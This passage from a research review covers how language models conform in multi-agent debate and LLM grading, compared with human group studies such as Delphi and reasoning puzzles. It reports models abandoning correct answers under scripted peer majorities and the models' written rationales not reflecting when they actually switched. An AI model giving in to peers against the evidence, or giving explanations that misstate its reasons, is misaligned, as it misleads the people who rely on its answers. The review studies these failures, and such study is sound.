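Early experiments on language models copied Asch's design. In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took questions that small open models, such as Llama 3 8B, had answered correctly and asked them again in a scripted dialogue in which one to nine earlier participants all gave the same wrong answer without explanation. Llama switched to the wrong answer more often as the number of participants grew. When the participants gave wrong answers chosen at random, so that no majority formed, Llama's accuracy barely fell. The models also switched more often on questions where they had been less confident, which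 is reasonable if the verdicts of others count as evidence.

Another result is harder to justify this way. The models conformed more often when the prompt listed each earlier participant's choice of B than when it stated once that all of them had chosen B. The two prompts contained the same information, so a model weighing the verdicts as evidence should have treated them alike. Tuning the models to follow instructions also reduced conformity, which does not fit well with Du and colleagues' suspicion that tuning on human feedback makes models agreeable.

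More recent models differ widely. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) tested four open models on questions that take two steps. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, for example, a model has to identify the country as Spain and then recall that Spain's capital is Madrid. After the model answered correctly, three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, and nobody mentioned the intermediate step. Ni and Zou then asked the model again, with its first answer either visible or hidden.

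They also checked whether models that gave in still represented the original intermediate step, such as Spain. They used the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal activity into the words it is poised to produce. The scores below show how often the original step ranked among the top 100 word pieces, minus the rate for an unrelated step. A score of zero means the lens found no trace of the original step.

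| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Gave in, first answer hidden | Original step, first answer visible | Original step, first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

Three of the four models gave in more often when their first answer was hidden, which is another reason to leave it in the prompt. The scores suggest that a model can state the majority's answer while still working out a premise of its own. Ni and Zou could sometimes bring back the original answer in the two Qwen models by pushing the internal activity towards the original step. This worked in 41% of cases for the smaller model and 19% for the larger, compared with 8% and 9% when they pushed towards an unrelated step.

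These results mean that the number of models agreeing at the end of a debate can overstate how far they agree internally. They do not show that the models still believed their first answers. A low score does not show that a model was persuaded either, because the score was also close to zero in three of the four models when a prompt ordered them to state a particular answer whatever they believed. Reading the internal activity is not yet a better way to vote, since in free debates between three copies of each model, the most common stated answer after one exchange was at least as accurate as the most common answer recovered with the lens.

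Like Asch's experiments, both studies used peers who were always wrong and started from answers that were right, so they could measure only harm. Harm and benefit are more evenly balanced with real peers. When Hao and colleagues showed copies of GPT-4o their peers' verdicts, corrections slightly outnumbered new errors. Following the majority can also be useful when a group needs a common answer more than a correct one. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) reports research in which AI agents reached consensus this way without being told to, and two follow-up studies suggesting that the same tendency leads them to adopt wrong answers. When there is a right answer to find, counting the models' private first answers is safer than showing the models each other's bare verdicts.

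### Earlier scores and AI graders

A model can also read another's verdict outside a debate. Many companies use language models to grade text, and the software may pass on a draft's earlier score when it submits a revision. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such scores on eight models. The models graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, and a grade of 4 or more meant acceptance. One prompt contained only the task, the text and the grading criteria. Another also described the text as a revision and included an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers had drawn this score at random from the range below 4, regardless of the text's quality.

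Seven of the eight models gave lower grades on average when they saw the additional lines. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's grades fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama 3.1 8B's hardly changed. The share of texts that reached the acceptance score fell by 22 percentage points with Claude and 14 with GPT-4.1.

The number itself may not have caused this. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1's average grade fell from 5.00 to 4.80 when the prompt described the text only as a revision, and to 4.36 when it also included an attempt number and an earlier score. Whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9 made almost no difference, although anchoring should have made the lower score reduce the grade more. Since every earlier score was below the acceptance mark, GPT-4.1 may have been responding to the implication that another grader had rejected the text. On a summarization task, however, its grades rose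 by about 0.27 points for each additional point in the earlier score.

Earlier labels also influenced GPT-4.1 when it checked marketing messages for compliance. Of 222 messages that an older classifier had labelled wrongly, GPT-4.1 labelled 21.6% correctly without seeing the old label and 11.3% when it saw it. Attaching a wrong label to another 219 messages lowered its accuracy on them from 76.3% to 68.5%.

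A warning to disregard earlier judgments eliminated this loss of accuracy on the 219 messages. It did not help on the summarization task, where the grade fell by 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it. Asking GPT-4.1 to analyse the text step by step before grading increased the drop to 0.63. The earlier scores in these tests were random, and a score from a competent grader could be informative. Still, a designer who wants independent grades should leave earlier scores out of the prompt rather than rely on a warning.

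## What reasons add in human groups

How much people gain from hearing one another's reasons depends on the task. On puzzles whose answer can be proved, one person who has found the solution can usually persuade the whole group. On forecasts and estimates, the gain is smaller and hard to distinguish from the effect of thinking about the question again. On matters of opinion, exchanging arguments can leave a group more extreme than its members were at the start.

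### The Delphi method and its feedback

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to collect forecasts from experts without a meeting. Belton, Wright and colleagues describe the usual steps in *Delphi with feedback of rationales*. Each expert answers alone and anonymously. A facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers without names, and the experts may then revise their own. The rounds continue until the group agrees or its disagreement stops shrinking. The group's answer is normally the mean or median of the last answers. Multi-agent debate follows much the same steps, except that the models usually read one another's full responses instead of a summary.

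RAND's *Experiments in Group Prediction* (1968) reports that answers usually converged, mainly between the first and second rounds, and that accuracy rose over the rounds wherever the researchers could check it. A later review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), found that Delphi beat a simple statistical combination of individual judgments in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. Delphi also beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. But the review found no consistent advantage over other structured procedures.

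The facilitator can send back statistics (such as the median estimate), the experts' written reasons, or both. Gene Rowe and George Wright compared these options in *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting* (1996). Their participants forecast economic and political events, then revised their forecasts under different conditions, including one with no feedback. Accuracy improved in every condition, even without feedback, so some of Delphi's benefit comes from asking people twice.

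Rowe and Wright wrote in a 2001 book chapter that people who received reasons changed their forecasts less than people who received statistics, but that their changes were more likely to be improvements. The 1996 results also supported what Delphi researchers call the theory of errors, in which the average improves because the less accurate members revise more. This may have happened in Becker and colleagues' decentralized networks.

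Meijering and Tobi (2016), in *The effect of controlled opinion feedback on Delphi features*, ran a similar comparison inside a real Delphi study. Some experts read only the others' rationales, and some also saw statistics on the group's ratings. Both sets changed their opinions by about the same amount, but agreement fell among those who saw rationales alone. This suggests that the convergence typical of Delphi comes largely from the statistics. The experiment did not measure accuracy, so we don't know from it whether the extra disagreement was useful.

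A single relevant fact can also help. In *The Delphi Method, IV* by Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), two groups answered 20 general-knowledge questions and revised their answers after seeing their group's median and quartiles. Adding a relevant fact to this feedback made the revised answers significantly more accurate, but adding more detailed statistics did not.

A more recent experiment casts some doubt on how closely people read one another's reasons. In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) asked 252 people ten yes-or-no questions about coming events, such as whether China and the United States would resume trade talks. After answering, each person read 6 to 18 other answers with rationales, two-thirds of which disagreed with their own answer. Some participants saw a single argument for each side, reworded in every rationale, while others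 saw three different arguments for each side.

Neither the variety of arguments nor people's initial confidence had a significant effect of its own on how often they changed their answers. If people had been weighing the arguments, three should have persuaded them more often than one. People who scored higher on a test of willingness to consider opposing evidence did change their answers more often. Because everyone saw both a majority and its reasons, we can't tell from the experiment how much the reasons added. But the result is consistent with Bolger and Wright's warning in *Improving the Delphi process* that pressure towards consensus persists in Delphi despite the anonymity.

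### Arguments against confidence

Clearer evidence that reasons help comes from puzzles. In one of the best known, someone pays $1.10 in total for a bat and a ball. The price of the bat is $1 higher than that of the ball, and the task is to work out what the ball cost. Most people answer 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents, since the bat then costs $1.05. Groups do much better than individuals on such puzzles, which may be because the person who has solved the puzzle explains the solution, or may be because that person simply sounds surer than everyone else.

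Trouche, Sander and Mercier tested these explanations against each other in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014). In their first experiment, 42 students in Paris answered the bat-and-ball problem and two like it. For each problem, they then read an earlier participant's printed answer and justification, with no indication of how confident that person had been. Students who had the wrong answer and read an argument for the right one switched in 18 of 40 cases, while none switched in the 35 cases where they had the right answer and read an argument for the wrong one.

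The second experiment used a logic puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at the unmarried Patrick, and if she isn't, the married Paul is looking at her. Most people say that it's impossible to tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married. Of 166 people who gave this answer, 65 changed their minds after reading one argument for the right answer, and 62 of those 65 could then explain it correctly. People who had been more confident in the wrong answer were no less likely to switch.

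These people were responding to the argument's logic, not just its wording. Trouche and colleagues altered the question so that "cannot be determined" became the right answer, and showed people the old arguments for both answers. Only one of the 26 people who had answered correctly switched to a wrong answer.

The last two experiments used face-to-face groups of Swiss students and French ten-year-olds. Excluding one of the children's problems, 26 groups had at least one member who had solved the problem alone, and 25 of them adopted the right answer. In 16 of the 26, no member with the right answer was more confident than everyone else in the group, but 15 of those groups still adopted it. These counts leave out one group of students who abandoned a member's right answer on the grounds that widowed people may be neither married nor unmarried.

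The students also worked alone on two more puzzles. One had the opposite answer, so a student who always answered "yes" could not solve both. Of the 55 students whose groups had reached the right answer, 31 solved both. This helps to rule out mere copying, which remained possible in Du and colleagues' gem example.

Confidence does matter in other studies. Trouche and colleagues cite an experiment by Zarnoth and Sniezek in which pairs solved easy mathematics problems. When the more confident partner was right, all 24 pairs chose that partner's answer, but when the more confident partner was wrong, 7 of 12 pairs still did. This may be partly because people who are right but unsure often don't speak up. Software that sends every model's response to its peers removes this problem.

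### Passing on answers and passing on arguments

Trouche and colleagues always gave the verdict along with the argument. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, tested the effect of verdicts without arguments. In their first study, 226 students in Lyon worked on the two puzzles above in 12 groups averaging 19 people. After five minutes of working alone, students in half the groups could discuss the problem with their neighbours. The rest could look at their neighbours' answer sheets but not talk.

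In the silent groups, seeing other people's answers did not speed up progress on either puzzle. In the groups that talked, the right answer spread rapidly, in one case from 3 students out of 24. Students who had just been convinced then convinced others. In one group, nobody had the right answer when the discussion began, and the group never found it.

Further online experiments with the marriage puzzle varied what people saw after answering. The table covers only those who first gave the usual wrong answer.

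| What they saw | Switched to the right answer |
|---|---|
| 45 of 50 earlier participants gave the right answer | 0% |
| 45 of 50 gave the wrong answer | 0% |
| 45 of 50 gave the right answer, plus an argument for each side | 62% |
| 45 of 50 gave the wrong answer, plus an argument for each side | 47% |
| The experimenters stated the right answer | 39% |
| The experimenters stated it and gave an argument | 78% |

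The difference between 62% and 47% was not statistically significant, and the study was too small to detect a modest effect of the majority. Still, a 90% majority without arguments changed nobody's mind, unlike the majorities in Asch's experiments. Asch's students had to answer aloud in front of the majority, while these participants were alone at a computer and often very sure of their first answer. Many people accepted the answer on the experimenters' word, but only 7 of these 22 could give a complete argument for it, compared with 25 of the 40 who had also read an argument.

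Claidière and colleagues also tested whether an argument degrades as people pass it on. Each participant read an argument from someone in the previous "generation" and then wrote their own. After eight generations, the arguments were about as persuasive as at the start. People seemed to rebuild the argument from their new understanding instead of memorizing it. When the argument they read left out steps, 18 of the 26 people who understood the answer's justification well enough to be convinced still wrote a complete argument. In the main chains, though, the researchers passed on only complete, correct arguments, so this doesn't show that good arguments would displace bad ones.

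Their simulation shows why it helps to read more than one argument. In it, a tenth of people solve the puzzle alone, and a correct argument convinces half of the others who read one. If each person reads one argument from the previous generation, the share who are right settles at about 18%. If each reads three, it settles at about half, because most people then read at least one correct argument. The simulation assumes that nobody abandons a right answer. That is reasonable for people solving these puzzles, but in Hao and colleagues' experiment GPT-4o abandoned right answers hundreds of times after seeing only verdicts.

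### Answers that can be demonstrated

Both puzzles have what the psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis called a demonstrable answer. In 1986 they listed the conditions under which a group member can show that an answer is right. The group must share a system of ideas, such as arithmetic, and have enough information to solve the problem using that system. Members who cannot find the solution must know enough to recognize it, and the member who has found it must have the ability, motivation and time to explain it.

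When these conditions hold, a reader can check the argument without trusting its source. It also makes little difference whether the message includes the verdict. For example, anyone who follows the two cases about Linda can see that the answer is yes.

The problem set aside earlier shows how one of the conditions can fail. A collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. The profit is €20, but many people say €10, reasoning that the collector loses €10 by buying the stamp back for more than he sold it for. In 13 groups at least one child had the right answer, but only 8 of those groups adopted it. Trouche and colleagues suggest that the children who were right could explain how to reach €20 but not why the reasoning behind €10 was wrong. An argument may therefore need to rebut the wrong answer as well as support the right one.

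Arguments can also favour the wrong answer when the group lacks the ideas needed to understand the right one. Trouche and colleagues discuss a study by Levin and Druyan in which children did worse on a physics problem after talking about it. The right answer depended on the difference between ordinary and angular speed. The children had probably never learned this difference, so those who were wrong may well have had the better arguments.

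Estimates and forecasts are even less demonstrable. An argument that trade talks will resume because both countries need them is sensible, but it doesn't prove that they will, and a reader has to judge how much weight to give it. This may be why written reasons have had weaker effects in Delphi studies than in puzzle groups. Even talking face to face may add little. In *Comparing Face-to-Face Meetings, Nominal Groups, Delphi and Prediction Markets*, Graefe and Armstrong had 227 people estimate ten percentages and found no significant overall difference in accuracy among the four methods.

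The chest-pain case lies somewhere in between. C can show that a long flight and a swollen calf make a clot more likely, and A and B know enough medicine to follow the argument. But C's argument cannot rule out pneumonia in the way that the argument about Linda rules out "cannot be determined", so only a scan could settle the diagnosis.

The members also need to disagree. Mercier argues that groups that reason together succeed because people are biased towards their own side when they produce arguments but more critical when they evaluate other people's. The more their opinions conflict, the more they evaluate each other's arguments. When everyone leans the same way, people mostly produce arguments for what they already think.

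### How arguments push groups to extremes

In 1961 James Stoner asked people to name the lowest chance of success at which a character in a short story should take a risk. In one story, an engineer was deciding whether to leave a secure job for a risky new company. After discussing the stories, groups tended to accept a lower chance of success than their members had accepted on average beforehand. Later experiments found that groups became more cautious on some stories, and that discussion could also intensify political attitudes. Psychologists use the term group polarization for this tendency of discussion to move a group's average opinion further in the direction it already leaned.

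Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur argued in the 1970s that the arguments themselves cause the shift. Suppose each of three people knows two arguments for taking the new job that the others haven't thought of, and all three know the same argument against it. Each starts with two arguments for and one against, and after the discussion each has six for and one against, which is a good reason to favour the job more strongly. If they had all started with the same three arguments, they would have learned nothing new from the discussion, and the theory predicts no shift.

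The competing explanation is social comparison. People like to see themselves as somewhat better than average by the standards of their group. If the group admires boldness, a member who learns that the others are just as bold will take a bolder position to stay ahead. On this account, learning the others' positions causes the shift, and their arguments are incidental.

The two explanations make opposite predictions about arguments without verdicts and verdicts without arguments. In a 1973 experiment, Burnstein and Vinokur arranged discussions in which nobody could tell whether a speaker was defending their own choice. Opinions still shifted when speakers were arguing for what they had chosen, but not when they were arguing against it, presumably because people have more and better arguments for the choice they made.

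Two years later, Burnstein and Vinokur tested the effect of learning other people's verdicts. Some participants learned what the others had chosen and then wrote down arguments about the same question. Others learned the choices but wrote about a different question, which left them little chance to think about the reasons for those choices. Only the first group shifted their own choices. Burnstein and Vinokur concluded that another person's verdict changes minds by prompting people to think of reasons for it. If language models do something similar, asking a model to reason carefully will not necessarily protect it from being swayed by a verdict it has seen. That would fit Kapetanovic and colleagues' finding that GPT-4.1's grades fell further when it analysed a text before grading it.

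Supporters of social comparison also had evidence. In 1976 Robert Baron and Gard Roper used an illusion in which a fixed point of light in a dark room seems to move. They told participants that seeing a lot of movement was a sign of intelligence. People who announced their estimates in front of others gave larger ones than people who answered privately. This task offers hardly anything to argue about, so exchanging arguments is unlikely to explain the result.

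Daniel Isenberg reviewed the research in 1986 and concluded that social comparison and persuasive arguments both contribute to polarization, often together, and that persuasive arguments tend to have the larger effect. Withholding verdicts should therefore reduce polarization without eliminating it.

A group can have good reason to move to a more extreme opinion. If three people each have an independent clue that makes an answer 70% likely, and the answer started at even odds, the three clues together make it 93% likely. A group that pools them should become more confident than any of its members was. But it can become overconfident when the arguments are a one-sided sample or repeat the same evidence. C can double-count reasons as well as verdicts, for example if A and B both point to the fever in the admission summary.

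## Experiments that separate reasons from verdicts in language models

Studies of people suggest that an argument can change minds when a majority's verdict alone does not, at least on puzzles. An ideal test of whether language models behave the same way would send a model four versions of a message: a peer's verdict alone, the reasons alone, both, and neither. Three studies from 2026 come close. Hao and colleagues tested every version except reasons alone. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, tested all four, although their reasons may often have revealed the verdict. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, compared verdicts, reasons and both, but showed them to a judge that ranked finished answers rather than to peers that could revise their own.

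In these studies, reasons generally influence other models more than bare verdicts do, but they do much less to improve the accuracy of the group's final answer.

### Adding reasons to verdicts

Hao and colleagues gave 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, to five copies of GPT-4o. The copies disagreed on about a fifth of the questions. On 1,040 of these contested questions, each copy answered again under three conditions, starting from the same first answer each time. In a reflection control, the copy saw only its own first answer. In another condition it also saw the other four copies' verdicts, and in the last it also saw both their verdicts and their reasoning.

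| What each copy saw besides its own first answer | Changed its answer | Individual accuracy, contested questions | Majority vote, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (First answers, before any second look) | | 36.9% | 76.22% |
| Nothing | 37.0% | 42.2% | 77.35% |
| Peers' verdicts | 46.9% | 44.5% | 77.18% |
| Peers' verdicts and reasons | 50.6% | 45.9% | 77.35% |

The copies changed their answers more often with each addition, and individually they were right more often. But the majority vote after the copies read reasons was no more accurate than the vote after each had reconsidered alone, and it took 57% more text to produce. Compared with reconsidering alone, exchanging reasons corrected the majority answer on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107.

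Individual accuracy can rise without improving the majority vote because many corrections happen on questions the majority already gets right. If three of five copies are right and their reasons persuade the other two, individual accuracy on that question rises from 60% to 100% while the majority answer stays the same.

In 487 cases, a copy kept its answer when it reconsidered alone and when it saw verdicts, but adopted a peer's answer when it also saw reasons. Of these switches, 146 went from wrong to right, 166 from right to wrong and 175 from one wrong answer to another. This count leaves out cases in which reasons stopped a copy from making a bad switch, so it makes reasons look less helpful than the small rise in individual accuracy does. Still, these numbers give little evidence that GPT-4o was sorting good arguments from bad ones.

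The number of peers that shared the copy's first answer mattered a great deal. The next table covers copies that had kept their answer when they reconsidered alone. For copies that started out wrong, it includes only cases where at least one peer was right.

| Peers sharing the first answer | Right to wrong, verdicts only | Right to wrong, with reasons | Wrong to right, verdicts only | Wrong to right, with reasons |
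|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 68.4% | 95.9% | 60.1% | 75.8% |
| 1 of 4 | 41.6% | 61.3% | 47.9% | 73.1% |
| 2 of 4 | 22.4% | 24.9% | 34.0% | 43.5% |
| 3 of 4 | 6.3% | 6.5% | 18.9% | 14.8% |

When at most one other copy agreed with it, a copy was much more likely to give up its answer if it read the others' arguments, whether or not that answer was right. A copy that was the only one with the right answer almost always abandoned it after reading them.

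In the bottom row, one peer disagrees with everyone else. When that peer was right, the copy accepted the correction 18.9% of the time after seeing only verdicts and 14.8% after also seeing reasons. The difference is about 11 of 270 cases and could be chance, but there is no sign that giving an argument helped the dissenter. In Trouche and colleagues' puzzle groups, by contrast, a single member with the right answer nearly always convinced the others. Here there were three arguments for the wrong answer against the dissenter's one, and exam questions often depend on knowledge that a reader can't check by following the reasoning.

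The number of correct peers also mattered when peers shared only their verdicts. Hao and colleagues took copies that had started out wrong and constructed four peers for each, varying how many were right. The copies ended up right 5.6% of the time with no right peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

Telling a model to change its answer only after finding a concrete reason why that answer was wrong did not help it choose which verdicts to accept. Hao and colleagues tested this instruction on the fifth of cases in which a switch seemed most likely. In those cases, harmful switches fell by 1.4 percentage points and beneficial switches by 2.1, with no detectable change in accuracy. The copies saw only verdicts in this test, so they had to come up with the reasons themselves.

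### Wrong answers with better arguments

A second experiment by Hao and colleagues held the question and a wrong answer fixed and varied how a single peer presented that answer. The peer either gave its verdict alone or added a claim that the verdict was correct, a paragraph of empty approval (for example, that the option fits the general direction of the question), or a plausible but mistaken rationale written for that question. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer.

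| Message from the peer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Verdict and a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Verdict and empty approval | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Verdict and a specific wrong rationale | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The specific rationale raised adoption by 17 to 31 percentage points over the verdict alone. This is the clearest evidence that reasons can spread errors more effectively than verdicts, and it holds for GPT-4o and both newer models.

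The levels are too high to describe an ordinary debate. Hao and colleagues drew the 500 cases from questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead. The prompt also presented the correct answer as each model's previous answer, but in 193 cases GPT-4o had actually first given the same wrong answer that the peer now proposed. In those cases, GPT-4o may have been returning to its original answer.

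Empty approval had no consistent effect. It made DeepSeek less likely to adopt the peer's answer than a bare verdict did, as if a poor argument counted against the peer. It seemed to make GPT-4o more likely to adopt the answer, but in another run with different wording, GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 65.6% of the time with empty approval and 63.6% with the verdict alone.

Every rationale in these experiments came with its verdict, so the experiments measure what reasons add to a verdict, not what reasons would do alone. The specific rationales were also longer than the other messages, and length alone might be persuasive.

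### Which models persuade which

A larger experiment suggests that length is not the main explanation, at least for the more resistant models. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) asked seven models 2,052 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Whenever a model answered correctly, they showed it an argument of one to ten sentences for a wrong option and asked again. They described the argument only as reasoning that supported another choice, and did not mention a person or model who disagreed.

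GPT-5.1 abandoned its correct answer 25.1% of the time after a one-sentence argument and 21.3% of the time after a ten-sentence one, a difference that could be chance. Longer arguments clearly worked better only on two smaller models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, where the share of answers changed was about ten percentage points higher with ten sentences than with one.

The differences between models were far larger. When models read arguments they had written in another session, they abandoned right answers between 17.5% (Qwen3.5-35B) and 97.3% (Llama 3.1 8B) of the time, averaged over all lengths. When Nikeghbal and colleagues then had the models read one another's arguments, which model was challenged explained 76.7% of the variation in how often answers changed, and which model wrote the argument explained 12.0%.

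Which model wrote an argument still mattered. GPT-5.1, Qwen3.5-35B and Gemma-4-26B were the hardest to mislead, and their wrong arguments were the most effective, changing other models' right answers at least 57% of the time on average, compared with 24% for Llama 3.1 8B's. In a mixed panel, a capable model that makes a mistake can therefore mislead weaker models more often than they can mislead it.

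The subject of the question also mattered. On average, models abandoned 20.9% of right answers in elementary mathematics and 80.8% in moral disputes. Eight of the ten subjects in which they did so least often were in science, technology or mathematics. This resembles the human pattern, in which arguments are most likely to lead people to the truth when people can check them, although the questions on moral disputes may also have less clear-cut answers.

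Nikeghbal and colleagues did not test arguments for right answers, so a model that changed few answers in their experiment could be either good at spotting flaws or stubborn. A stubborn model would also resist correction.

### Taking the verdict out of the message

Batra and colleagues came closest to testing reasons without verdicts. They used three small open models, Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each debating in groups of three copies. Their 2,400 questions covered knowledge and reasoning, moral and political values, and requests that a model might need to refuse. They took situations in which a copy was about to read at least one peer that disagreed with it, and prepared four versions of the message:

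- the peers' full responses
- only the line with each peer's final answer
- the responses without that line
- no peer responses at all

They then measured how far each version moved the reader towards the peer's answer, before the reader had written any reasoning of its own. Let X be the reader's earlier answer and Y the answer of a peer that disagrees. The software makes the model answer at once and reads off the probability it gives each option. The measure is

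*m* = ln *p*(Y) − ln *p*(X)

and the effect of a message is the value of *m* with that message minus its value with no peer responses. The unit is the logit. A shift of 1 logit multiplies the odds of Y against X by about 2.7.

| Shift towards the peer's answer in Qwen (logits) | Final answer only | Response without the final-answer line | Full response |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 0.59 | 1.31 | 1.95 |
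| Knowledge and reasoning | 1.01 | 1.93 | 2.86 |
| Values | 0.60 | 1.39 | 1.97 |
| Safety and refusal | 0.25 | 0.66 | 1.23 |

If a reader would choose Y over X 10% of the time with no message, a shift of 0.59 raises this to about 17%, a shift of 1.31 to about 29%, and the full response to about 44%.

Batra and colleagues define the share of influence due to reasoning as the effect of reasoning divided by the sum of the separate effects of reasoning and verdicts. This share is 69% for Qwen (1.31 / (0.59 + 1.31)) and 60% for Gemma. For Llama, they report it only on questions about values, where it is 66%, close to the other two models' shares on the same questions.

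These shares probably overstate the effect reasons would have without a verdict. A model that works step by step often names its answer before the last line, for instance by writing that the result is 12, which matches option C. Batra and colleagues deleted only the last line, and they don't report checking how often the remaining text still stated the answer. Even after a thorough edit, the conclusion of many arguments would still be obvious, as with the clear X-ray and the swollen calf.

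If the remaining text stated the answer, the final line should have added little to it. Gemma's results fit that expectation, since the two separate effects add up to 0.43 logits more than the effect of the full message. But in Qwen the two effects add up almost exactly to the full message's effect, and in Llama they add up to 0.69 logits less, so this comparison doesn't settle whether the remaining text stated the answer. The experiment does show that a message with its reasoning moved these models further than a bare verdict.

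### Answers chosen before the reader's reasoning

Batra and colleagues also tested when a model settles on an answer. They took responses in which a copy had changed its answer, and forced the copy to answer right after reading the round's message, before it had written anything. The table shows how often this forced answer matched the copy's eventual answer.

| Model | After reading peers | After reconsidering alone |
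|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

So in about half or more of these changes, the copy had settled on its new answer by the time it finished reading, and the explanation it then wrote could not have caused the change. Asking a model why it switched is therefore a poor way to find out. The copy may still have taken its peers' arguments into account, because a model can take in an argument while reading it.

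In the next round, a copy that has just switched its answer sends its peers a new rationale, which looks like a second, independent argument for that answer. Often the copy had already adopted the answer from another copy before producing the argument.

It might be better, then, to have models write their rationales before they choose an answer. *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026) offers some support. In its experiments, six copies of Qwen2.5-7B exchanged short rationales over 20 rounds on exam questions. In one test, the copies agreed more and were right more often when they wrote each rationale before choosing an answer than when they wrote it afterward. But they did about as well when the researchers shuffled the rationales so that these no longer matched their original answers. The benefit may therefore have come from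 reasoning before answering, or from having relevant text in the prompt, rather than from readers weighing each argument against its conclusion.

The stated author of a message also affects how much it sways a model. Batra and colleagues swapped the text of a copy's own previous response with that of a peer, so that the peer's argument appeared under the copy's own name. This moved the copy towards that argument by 0.75 logits in Qwen, 1.09 in Llama and 1.30 in Gemma, which multiplies the odds by between two and four. Moving the text to a different place in the prompt had almost no effect. In an experiment by Nikeghbal and colleagues, all seven models abandoned right answers more often when the prompt said that they had written the opposing argument themselves. The average increase was 7.1 percentage points, and the largest was 18.7.

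*When Identity Skews Debate* found that authorship labels usually pushed models towards the peer's answer, so the direction of the effect seems to depend on the set-up. But in all these experiments, a label changed how much weight models gave an argument without changing its content, which is another reason to leave the labels out.

There is a better case for describing the author's reliability, since reliability is relevant evidence. Batra and colleagues described a peer as either a professor or a member of the public, and gave it a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. In all three models, the record had more influence than the title. A professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description.

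### Agreement after many rounds

If reading peers' responses changes a model's answer this readily, the copies' errors should become more alike during a debate. Batra and colleagues compared debates between copies of a model with the same copies reconsidering alone for the same number of rounds. After three rounds, debate was more accurate than a vote on the first answers by 1.2 percentage points in Qwen and Gemma and by 0.5 in Llama, where the gain could be due to chance. Unanimous wrong answers were more common after debate than after solitary reconsideration in every model, by 3.1 points in Qwen, 3.6 in Gemma and 7.4 in Llama.

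The copies also debated 600 of the questions for twelve rounds each. On questions where the copies had disagreed at first, three debating copies ended up equivalent to between 1.02 and 1.07 effective independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for copies that reconsidered alone.

Any procedure that ends in agreement will produce a fall towards one, because copies that all give the same answer are right or wrong together. This would do no harm if the group agreed on the right answer, but in these debates the minority usually just joined the majority. Of the three-round debates that started with a two-to-one split and ended unanimously, 73% to 83% settled on the majority's initial answer, so the lone copy's arguments seldom won over the other two.

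The models in these debates shared full responses, so the results can't show whether the verdicts or the reasons caused the loss of independence. They do show that sharing reasons along with verdicts does not prevent it. A developer who sees three copies agree after a long debate should give that agreement little more weight than one copy's answer.

### Separating arguments from answers

Ji and colleagues tested a procedure that breaks the link between arguments and verdicts. They gave 2,450 difficult medical questions to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, and ran each procedure three times. In their open committee, five copies of the model answered separately, then read one another's answers, confidence and evidence under each author's name, and answered again. A final judge read the responses from both rounds and chose an answer.

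The alternative was an anonymous evidence board. Five copies also answered separately, but there was no second round. Software pooled their evidence and removed the authors' names, the vote count for each answer, and the explicit links between evidence and answer options. The final judge chose an answer based on this board.

| Procedure | Accuracy | Text used, relative to one answer |
|---|---|---|
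| One answer | 39.88% | 1.0 |
| Vote among five answers | 41.06% | 5.0 |
| Open committee | 42.20% | 10.7 |
| Anonymous evidence board | 41.89% | 6.1 |

The committee's gain over the vote was small but statistically reliable. The board's gain was slightly smaller and could be due to chance, though the board needed only slightly more text than the vote.

The two procedures differed more clearly on questions where the most common first answer was wrong and a less common one was right. A plain vote gets these questions wrong by definition. The committee chose the popular wrong answer on 73.25% of them and the board on 59.61%. Hiding verdicts is meant to have this effect, since a judge that can't see which answer is popular can't simply follow it.

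But the board was no more accurate overall, so it must have either chosen a different wrong answer on these questions or abandoned popular answers that were right on others. The committee also had a second round and the board did not, so the missing links may not explain the whole difference.

Both procedures discarded many correct answers that the copies had given at first. In every procedure that started from five answers, the share of questions with at least one correct first answer was 13 to 14 percentage points higher than the share with a correct final answer.

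In a separate test, Ji and colleagues varied only what a judge could read. They had DeepSeek rank the candidate answers in 713 sets of eight, each containing right answers that were outnumbered by wrong ones. The score is the chance that the judge ranks a right candidate above a wrong one from the same set, so guessing would score 0.5.

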